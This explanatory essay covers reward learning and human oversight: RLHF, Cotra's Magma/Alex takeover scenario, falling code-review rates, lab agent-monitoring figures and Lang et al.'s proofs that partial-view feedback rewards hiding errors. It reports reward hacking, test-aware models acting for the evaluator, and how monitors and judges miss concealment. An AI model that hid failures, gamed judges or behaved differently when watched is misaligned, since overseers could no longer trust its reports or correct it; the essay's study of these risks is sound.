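# Reward maximisation and human oversight when AI outpaces human understanding

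## What are reward, oversight and deployment, and where does the problem begin?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The system does something, a scoring procedure gives that behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The cycle then repeats. *Part 1*, a chapter from an introductory course by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presents the method as a formal version of the everyday idea that agents tend to repeat behaviour they are rewarded for and stop behaviour they are punished for.

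Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. Over many rounds, the actions that kept the room near 70°F become more probable, until the thermostat turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A rule like this, which determines what action to take in each situation, is called a policy. In a chatbot, the policy is the trained network, which takes in the conversation so far and outputs probabilities for what to write next.

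An episode is the stretch of actions that training scores together. For a chatbot that usually means one prompt and one answer, but for an agent that repairs software it may mean hours of work on one bug. If rewards arrive at several points in the episode, the algorithm credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, called the return. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the return from a given step is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds only about 0.35. According to Lambert, chatbot training usually drops the discount and gives the whole answer one score, so a careful sentence and a sloppy one in the same answer get the same credit. The return does not include anything that happens after the episode ends.

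OpenAI also writes that the agent's goal is to maximise its return, and that people often say the policy is "trying to maximize reward". This is a fair description of the algorithm, but it is a guess about the system that training produces. The thermostat's finished rule, for example, contains a temperature and a heater switch but no reward.

### Where the score comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how annotators see two candidate answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. If someone is panicking about a presentation, for instance, the candidates might be a curt reply and a warm one, and most annotators will presumably pick the warm one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices.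 It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of 1 means that the higher-scored answer should be preferred about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read, though Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy at best.

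The proxy can fail as soon as a person gives a score, because the score records how the behaviour looked to that person. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The resulting policy held the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it, and people scored it highly.

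When a task has a checkable answer, developers can score it without judges. A short program compares the final line of a maths solution with the known result, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that such a check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time, and that flattery does not raise the score as it can with a learned scorer. Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes explicit that even for code the check is one-sided, because a failed test is evidence that the program is wrong, while a pass shows only that the tests found none of the faults they look for. For example, a calendar function can pass every test and still fail on 29 February.

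The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model, a set of tests or a monitor. In practice developers mix them. OpenAI lets customers build graders from exact text matching, text similarity, a second language model or code. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's manual for a training service it is now winding down, gives an example involving questions about a firm's security policy. Half the score comes from an exact match on "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half from a second model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1.

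In the same manual, OpenAI tells customers to check, before using the method, that qualified experts working separately with the same information arrive at the same answer, and to avoid tasks in which a lucky guess scores well. Reward is easiest to trust on tasks that meet these sensible conditions, but much of the work people would like to hand over to AI does not meet them.

### Watching the system

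Oversight means checking what a system does, by people or with tools, and having the power to correct it. It includes scoring answers during training, as well as reading an agent's activity log and revoking its password. Deployment means using a system where its actions affect the world outside the laboratory, even if it is still being trained. An agent that deletes files on a customer's server is in deployment, but one that deletes them in a disposable copy of a database is not.

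Many current language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting, which gives their overseers an unusual source of information. A model planning a train journey might write down the connection time, notice that it is too short, and start again with an earlier train. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as thinking out loud and argues for reading the steps as a safety measure, but warns that they are an incomplete record of the computation behind the answer.

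Sometimes a model's written reasoning is about the test itself. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, an operator told one model to carry out a pour. The model wrote that the environment was "a simulated eval" and that refusing might be the correct response. It then reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. Across the hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the researchers found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single response and 6% of episodes in which the model controlled the robot step by step.

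This is an instance of situational awareness, a system's ability to identify facts about itself and its circumstances and use them when it acts. The term in this sense comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She described a spectrum, starting with a video game character that shows no sign of knowing that anything exists outside the game. A dog can grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a student of English may know exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks. Ngo and colleagues add that calling a system situationally aware does not imply that it is conscious, and that researchers can test for situational awareness by behaviour alone.

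Some AI models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote of this to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which guessed mid-task that someone had planted an odd sentence as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. The same paper cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best of nine models scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 where the model worked as an agent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This awareness has already hindered oversight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

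Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations a system met in training and those in which it later has to act. Cotra gives the example of an image classifier that learns from sharp, well-lit photographs and then has to work on dark or blurry ones. In such unfamiliar situations, called off-distribution, the system may perform poorly, but it may also competently do the wrong thing. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When the agent later faced a maze with both a gem and some other yellow object, it went for the yellow object. "Fetch the gem" and "fetch the yellow thing" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the researchers could not have used the training scores to determine which rule the agent was learning.

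### Magma and Alex

Cotra's essay is probably the first detailed attempt to examine together, in one worked case, what happens to reward, oversight and the trained system when the system moves into a setting its makers don't understand. She acknowledged that many of the ideas were older, naming Paul Christiano as the main influence on her views about alignment and crediting Carl Shulman with introducing her to many of the key arguments.

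In the story, an imaginary company called Magma trains one large neural network, Alex, to do the work of a research scientist at a computer. Alex receives images of a screen and outputs keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in large bodies of data, then to imitate what people do at their desks. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including maths puzzles, strategy games, software, factual questions and business advice. People judge the results, sometimes by their own impression and sometimes by a measure such as a game score. Cotra compares this to an employee whose fate depends on the opinion of a boss who looks at sales figures. She calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and stresses that in 2022 it needed no new technique, only more tasks, more labour and a bigger network.

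The scenario rests on three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined, if so inclined. The second is that human feedback scales far, meaning that the same recipe, with larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce systems that advance science on their own. The third, the "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against an AI takeover. Cotra thought the second assumption plausible enough to examine but did not defend it. She adopted the other two without believing that they were necessarily true, because she wanted to see what would happen if nobody did anything special. She concluded, through further argument, that a takeover would then be more likely than not.

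Magma's "naive" safety effort is thorough. Its staff look for bad behaviour, build training cases that penalise it, train Alex again, and test on fresh cases to see whether the behaviour has gone. They repeat this until they can't devise a test in which Alex does anything deceitful, illegal or harmful. Cotra thought companies already made their commercial products safer in broadly this way, and she expected it to remove the faults that people can understand and test for.

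The arrangement mostly works while Alex is in the laboratory. Alex runs on Magma's own servers with downloaded parts of the internet, and engineers can shut it down or restore an earlier version. Evaluators can inspect its answers, but they have blind spots, and Cotra expected Alex to earn extra reward by playing to them, much as the student writes for the professor. Asking Alex to justify its answers helps more in some fields than in others. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* that a mathematical proof is easy to check and settles the matter, whereas evaluators in economics or public policy have to weigh less conclusive evidence, which a skilled writer can slant. The harm stays small, though, because Alex can affect very little from inside the laboratory.

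Then Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the outside world and has them do research. The copies design chips, improve software and earn money, which lets Magma run more and faster copies. Soon the researchers are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can't tell whether a factory in Tulsa should make more widgets this quarter. They can still see whether profits are rising and whether people seem to be better off, so they reward those results.

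In Cotra's story, training continues after deployment, although "deployment" usually means releasing a finished product. Magma keeps adjusting Alex according to how well the copies' research turns out. The crude measures it uses therefore shape Alex's policy as well as letting problems go unnoticed. If some copies raise reported profits by keeping a cost out of the records, and nobody notices, the next round of training makes that kind of bookkeeping more likely.

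Ngo and colleagues, writing about the same problem in the same year, assumed for simplicity that training stops before deployment begins. In their version, new surroundings can only bring out tendencies the system acquired in training. In Cotra's version, training continues after deployment, so a system that started with harmless habits could still learn worse ones from well-meaning people who could no longer see the details. The two versions call for different precautions, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for the other.

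Cotra called this scenario highly simplified and, in its exact form, very unlikely. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and systems that developers improve continuously over many years, with "no real line" between deploying one model and training the next. She thought her main arguments would still apply in that world, but that it would be less frightening because people would have longer to develop safer methods and experiment on weaker systems. That seems right, but without a clear line between models, there may be no particular point at which anyone at Magma can say they have stopped understanding what they are scoring.

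A company in Magma's position therefore has three questions to answer. The first is what its feedback teaches once the people who give it see only results and appearances. The second is what checks are still possible when the work is too fast and strange to follow, and when the system may be able to tell a test from real use. The third is what Alex was actually trained to pursue. A long record of good behaviour in the laboratory would fit a system that aims to do the job well, one that aims to please its judges and one that aims at the recorded number, just as the yellow gem fitted two different rules until the researchers changed the maze.

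## How far has human understanding fallen behind the AI systems in use?

People can lose track of an AI system's work in at least three ways. There may be more output than anyone has time to read. A person may read all of it and still be unable to tell whether it is any good. Or a test or proof-checking program may establish that the output is correct although nobody yet knows why it works. Cotra's imaginary company has all three problems at once. In 2026 they mostly occur separately, in different kinds of work, and researchers have begun to measure some of them.

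### More code than people can read

Volume is easiest to measure in software, because programmers keep records of who read what. In most shared projects, a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and accepts it or asks for corrections. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collected these records for 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI tools that write whole changes were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests each quarter.

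By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests carried a trace of an AI tool, such as an automatic signature. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace. The 337 regular contributors in the study submitted a median of 17,700 lines of code that quarter, up from 6,300 in early 2024.

The researchers counted 42 accounts separately because each had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, which suggests automation. They chose these accounts by volume alone and did not examine whether AI wrote the code.

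| Source of the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, trace of AI | no such changes found | 71% | no such changes found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts, but they write fewer than half as many comments per line as in 2024. Four out of five changes from the high-volume accounts are now accepted without another person's review, and these accounts' share of all accepted changes has grown from 4.7% to 15.2%. Some of that drop in review comes from newer or quieter projects entering the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts'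 changes in June 2026. But comments per line on ordinary accounts' changes fell about as steeply in those repositories as elsewhere.

The halving exaggerates how much less attention each change gets, because the changes have grown. By the paper's totals, the average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the comments on it fell from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. Some of the extra lines are presumably in tool-generated files that nobody meant to read, since the count includes such files. Reviewers may also leave small points to automated reviewers, whose comments the study excludes. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in comments does not prove that people understand less, but there is now about twice as much code for each comment.

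### What the laboratories report about themselves

The volume is probably greater inside the leading AI companies, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share passed 90% in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The code contributed per engineer per day was also over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing.

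An earlier Anthropic figure showed an eightfold rise in code merged per day, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, noted that this does not mean eight times as much research. Using his own models, he estimated that the rise more than doubled a researcher's output, though he said that colleagues disagreed. But anyone who wants to understand the code has to read all of it, including the parts that contribute little to the research.

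Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes beyond code to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, steers and approves. They point out that none of this requires the person to understand the result. A researcher could ask for a better way to filter training data, see a test score rise, and approve the new filter without knowing what it removes.

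Claude also did much of the work of measuring automation at Anthropic. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of automation.

The same report gives figures for how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. One automated system checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. Another checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. This may be a sensible use of scarce attention if those 50 are the worst, but people can only know that if they trust the software that ranks them.

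Some staff describe the change more bluntly. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, perhaps from the people most affected by the change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports more generally that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

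There is also evidence that people still direct the most important work. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping researchers. But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The people who run training presumably still know how the main parts work, even if they no longer read much of the code.

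### Whether people can judge what they read

More reviewers would help with the volume of AI work only if they could recognise its faults. The work can become too hard for reviewers to judge because it gets harder, or because they never acquire the skills to check it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI keeps programmers from acquiring those skills.

In one experiment, 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to do two short exercises with it. One exercise was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. In the first pilot study,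 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. A summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, gives a slightly wider gap, with average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished the second exercise, while four people without it did not.

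The gap was widest on the questions about debugging, the skill that someone supervising AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation for the result. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Four people who kept asking it to find and repair faults did worst, taking 31 minutes and averaging 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

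The experiment has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write and run code on their own to leave people with even less understanding, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, which matters at least as much for oversight over the next few years.

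Other experiments found effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised trial with 211 participants by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. The review also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the losses concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. So AI can probably teach people to judge its work, but the people who hand over the most work learn the least, and deadlines give people a good reason to hand over a lot.

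*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, found that those who only partly verified AI-written code also tended to lose their grasp of it and their sense that it was theirs. Seniority did not reliably prevent this. Shared team conventions gave developers another way to understand the code. If every part of a program handles errors the same way, for example, a developer can find her way around code she did not write.

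It is much harder to measure whether AI's work is becoming too difficult for even skilled judges to assess. An experimenter can give people a problem with a known answer and see whether they accept a wrong solution. But when nobody can judge the work, the experimenter has no known answer to check their judgments against.

### Verified before anyone understands it

In mathematics, a result can now be checked very reliably before people understand it. A clear example from October 2026 concerns a basic problem in logic. The problem starts with a number of statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the question as how long it takes to find out whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every combination of n statements takes up to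 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than a million billion when n is 50.

According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could do fundamentally better. More precisely, when each condition involves three statements, every method would need at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Refuting it required a method whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, such as one that takes 2^(√n) steps. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for many proofs that other problems are hard.

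On 26 October an OpenAI model refuted it. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that spells out every step so a small program can check that it follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if no human has followed the argument. Computer scientists could therefore rely on the result before they understood the ideas behind it.

People still had to check what the program had accepted. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that a person has to read the formal statement of a machine-checked theorem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the statement and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, and that its bound, though weaker than the paper's, is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

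A mathematician's account, *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describes an earlier case. In May 2026, a company's system took about a week to translate an entire AI-written paper into Lean. The paper gave a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. When the mathematician and a colleague looked at the Lean version, they found that its proof assumed a deep theorem of number theory, which had not itself been machine-checked. Someone who heard only that a computer had verified the counterexample would not have known about this assumption.

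Szeider also worked out a limitation that OpenAI's paper does not state. The version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a problem that large. The theorem removes the basis for a large body of theory, but the algorithm does not speed up any calculation that anyone can run. A company that rebuilt its scheduling software around the algorithm because it heard it was faster would have misunderstood what the proof showed, even though the proof is correct.

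Human understanding can catch up quickly after a machine gets ahead, however. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is good evidence, but conditions were unusually favourable because the problem was famous, the proof was public and did not change while people studied it, and many experts badly wanted to understand it. In contrast, a company's internal code has few readers and changes every day, and explaining it brings little credit.

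### Which work still has a trustworthy check

The proof was easy to trust because a short formal statement specified exactly what had to be true, and the program checked every step. Most software has tests instead. Anthropic studied how people use its coding tool and found that people in every major occupation complete coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. It counted a task as complete if there was evidence such as passing tests or saved work. An accountant can therefore get a working script that she can't read. She may be able to check it reasonably well by comparing its totals with last year's accounts, but that won't reveal whether the script also sends customer data to an outside server.

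Code for AI research is harder to oversee, even though it also comes with tests. Bodkin and colleagues note that its flaws can carry over into the models it trains, where they may be impossible to detect and are hard to remove. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for the work. They also argue that the volume of AI output threatens human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. That seems right for code at present, since reviewers can mostly understand the code but no longer have time to read all of it.

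The only check on business advice, policy analysis and the conclusions of open-ended research is still a person with enough time and skill to notice what is wrong. Someone who has delegated most of the work may lack both the time and the skill.

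## What does feedback teach when the person giving it cannot see or judge everything?

When a person scores work they cannot follow, the training algorithm still treats the score as a fact about the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what a system learns from such scores. They had ordinary situations in mind, such as a user clicking thumbs-up after ChatGPT has searched the web. The user sees the answer but not the pages the model read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such clicks.

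### A judge who sees everything

Let s stand for everything that happened in an episode, and let G(s) be its return, meaning how good the episode really was by the judge's own values. The judge compares two episodes, s and s′, and prefers s with probability

P(s over s′) = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better episode. When β is 1, a difference of 1 gives the judge a 73% chance of picking the better episode, the same figure given earlier for reward models. This judge makes mistakes, but rarely when one episode is much better than the other.

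A trainer can also use the formula to work backwards from people's choices to G. If people prefer s to s′ 73% of the time, then G(s) must be 1 higher than G(s′). With enough comparisons, the trainer can calculate the difference in G between any two episodes, then set one episode to zero and calculate the rest. Adding the same constant to every episode would not change anyone's choices, so the trainer cannot learn the constant from comparisons, but it would not change which behaviour is best either. A judge who sees everything therefore supplies enough information to find the best policy, even if the judge often errs on close calls.

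### A judge who sees only the log

The judge may see only part of what happened, such as a log file O(s) left by episode s. Different episodes can leave the same log, so the judge has to guess which episode occurred. B(s′ | o) is the probability the judge gives to episode s′ after reading log o. The judge scores the log by averaging G over the possible episodes, weighted by these probabilities.

The training algorithm does not take this guesswork into account. It credits the judge's score to the episode that actually took place, and so it infers a different return:

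G_obs(s) = the sum, over all episodes s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

G_obs is how good an episode looks to the judge. Two episodes that leave the same log get the same G_obs, however different they really are. Lang and colleagues call a policy's average G_obs J_obs, and its average G is called J. Training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, but the judge wanted the one with the highest J.

The paper's running example is an assistant that installs software and can add a short command that discards error messages. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a failed installation is worth 0 if the error is visible and −1 if it is hidden, because the user finds out later. A successful installation is worth 4 and leaves no message. When the log shows no error, the judge believes there is a 0.6 probability that the installation succeeded.

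The judge then scores a silent log at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.0. When an installation fails, hiding the error earns 2.0 and showing it earns 0, so training reinforces hiding even though it makes the real outcome worse. If q is the probability the judge assigns to success, a silent log scores 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1, which is positive whenever q exceeds 0.2. A judge who expects three out of four silent logs to conceal a failure (q = 0.25) would therefore still reward concealment.

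### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes with two quantities. An episode's overestimation error, E⁺, is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error, E⁻, is how much worse it looks than it is. Each is zero if the judge makes no mistake in that direction. In the made-up example, a hidden failure looks worth 2 but is worth −1, so its overestimation error is 3. A silent success looks worth 2 but is worth 4, so its underestimation error is 2.

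They then average these errors over everything a policy does and compare the trained policy with a reference, here the best policy by the judge's real values. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the judge than the reference does and the judge overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it is really worse than the reference and the judge underestimates it less. An overjustifying policy gives up too much real performance to inform the judge. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in great detail, leaving no time to plan the next step.

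Their central theorem is that whenever the judge's partial view leads training to a worse policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, with no random noise in the log. It also assumes that the trainer has unlimited comparisons and treats the judge as someone who sees everything. The trained policy must look best to the judge without being the best, and the theorem compares it with a policy that is the best but doesn't look it.

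The proof is short. For any episode, at least one of the two errors is zero, and the other is the whole gap between appearance and reality. So E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G for every episode, and the same equation holds for a policy's averages:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Call the trained policy π and the best policy π*. Since π looks better and π* is better, appearance exceeds reality by more for π than for π*. Replacing each gap with the errors that make it up, and rearranging, gives

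[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0,

where the errors are now averages. If two numbers add up to more than zero, at least one of them is positive. If the left bracket is positive, the judge overestimates π more than π*, and π also looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, the judge underestimates π less than π*, and π is also worse, which is overjustification.

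This is close to bookkeeping, so it is hard to dispute, but it describes only the form a failure will take and does not predict how often training fails or how much is lost. "Deceptive" refers only to the effect on the judge and does not require the system to intend or understand anything. The model also leaves out what the system tells people about its own work. False reports, such as an AI claiming imaginary gains on savings it manages, would presumably make matters worse.

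A policy can be good even if the judge misjudges it, and a policy the judge underrates can still be the wrong choice. In one of the paper's examples, the best action and a disastrous one look identical to the judge, who sensibly gives both a low rating. Training then settles on a mediocre action, even though the judge underrates it.

### Why a more suspicious judge may not help

The judge may need to do more than distrust silent logs. In the paper's version of the installer, the assistant first installs graphics drivers and then has to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. A success always leaves a message, so silence means either that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. Compared with stopping after the drivers, a success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the judge dislikes the concealment itself.

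If the judge assigns probability p to a silent log hiding a failure, the log scores −p(5 + r). This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the judge would have to be more than 83% sure that the log hides a failure before training stopped favouring the silent log over a visible failure.

A judge that suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should not attempt it. A judge who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure scores an untouched system at −5.4, which is worse than the score for a visible failure. Training therefore selects a logged attempt that will probably fail, because the judge can see from the log that the assistant is not hiding anything. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no fixed level of suspicion leads training to the right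 policy. Hiding errors always looks better to the judge than not trying, because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success.

In another example, the second package is NumPy, a Python library, and a normal success produces no message. The assistant can instead use a verbose setting that reports success in a long log, which the judge would prefer not to read. A quiet success adds 5, a verbose success adds 4 and a visible failure subtracts 1. The table below shows four cases from the paper, with values relative to stopping after the first package and r set to 1.

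| Task and chance of success | What the judge makes of a silent log | Best policy and its real value | Policy that training selects and its real value | How good that policy looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure, 50% no attempt | Install with normal log: 2.5 | Install and hide errors: 2.0 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure, 10% no attempt | Do not try: 0 | Install with normal log: −3.5 | −3.5 |
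| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success, 10% no attempt | Install quietly: 2.0 | Do not try: 0 | 4.5 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success, 90% no attempt | Install quietly: 2.0 | Install with verbose log: 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the NumPy task, feedback teaches the assistant to skip the installation if the judge is trusting, and to produce a detailed log if the judge is distrustful. Installing NumPy quietly never gets the best rating, whatever the level of trust, because skipping the installation leaves the same empty log without risking a visible error.

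Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulation. They calculated how an artificial judge would choose between every pair of possible episodes, fitted a reward to those choices, and computed the policy that maximised it. The CUDA policy switched exactly where predicted, and the NumPy policy did so in all but four of the settings they tried. This confirms the calculations, but the simulation involved no people or language models.

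A judge cannot always get around the problem by voting strategically, either. The paper describes a choice among three actions. The best action and a worse one normally look the same, but the best action occasionally leads to the third action's outcome, which looks different. Whichever appearance the judge prefers, training selects an action that produces it every time. The best action does not produce either appearance every time, so training never selects it.

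### What a trainer can recover by modelling the judge

Part of the problem is that the training algorithm assumes the judge saw everything. A trainer who knew the judge's beliefs could interpret the same feedback more accurately. For example, the simulated claw described earlier won praise by hovering in front of a ball. A trainer who knew that the judge thought the claw was holding the ball could credit the praise to holding the ball.

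Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs, a trainer may be unable to choose between two sets of values. This happens when the difference between them has the same average, under the judge's beliefs, for every log the judge might see. In their notation, the remaining ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, plus a harmless constant. Ker B is the set of changes to the returns that leave the judge's score for every log unchanged, and im Γ is the set of returns that can arise from rewards on individual states.

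The CUDA task has this ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. The judge's choices therefore determine only an average value for the two cases. A trainer could raise the value of succeeding with errors suppressed, lower the value of succeeding without suppressing them, and still match every choice the judge made. The inferred values could then favour the command that hides failures. The NumPy task does not have this ambiguity, because the same rewards also appear in episodes that the judge can tell apart.

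When the researchers gave the algorithm the judge's true beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four cases in the table but still hid errors in the first CUDA case. They attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback left that case ambiguous too. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the recovered values.

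A person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer are far too numerous to write down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling a few features that people care about instead. An episode's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The person's score is calculated with the same values, but from the features they believe are present. This model also covers a judge who sees everything and still cannot assess it, such as someone who reads every line of an attempted proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

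Suppose the two features of an answer are "correct" and "well written", and the judge assumes that every well-written answer is correct. The trainer can then learn only the combined value of the two features from the scores, and cannot tell whether the judge would be happy with a well-written answer they knew was wrong. If the judge also scores some well-written answers that they know to be wrong, the trainer can separate the two values. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features people believe they see linearly span all the combinations the system can produce. They propose building approximate models of people's beliefs from existing AI models, but they have not tested this.

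### The judge who knows the policy

The main limit on the theory is that J_obs equals J when the judge knows exactly what policy they are scoring, understands how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. This ideal judge still gets single episodes wrong, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a policy gains nothing by looking better than it is.

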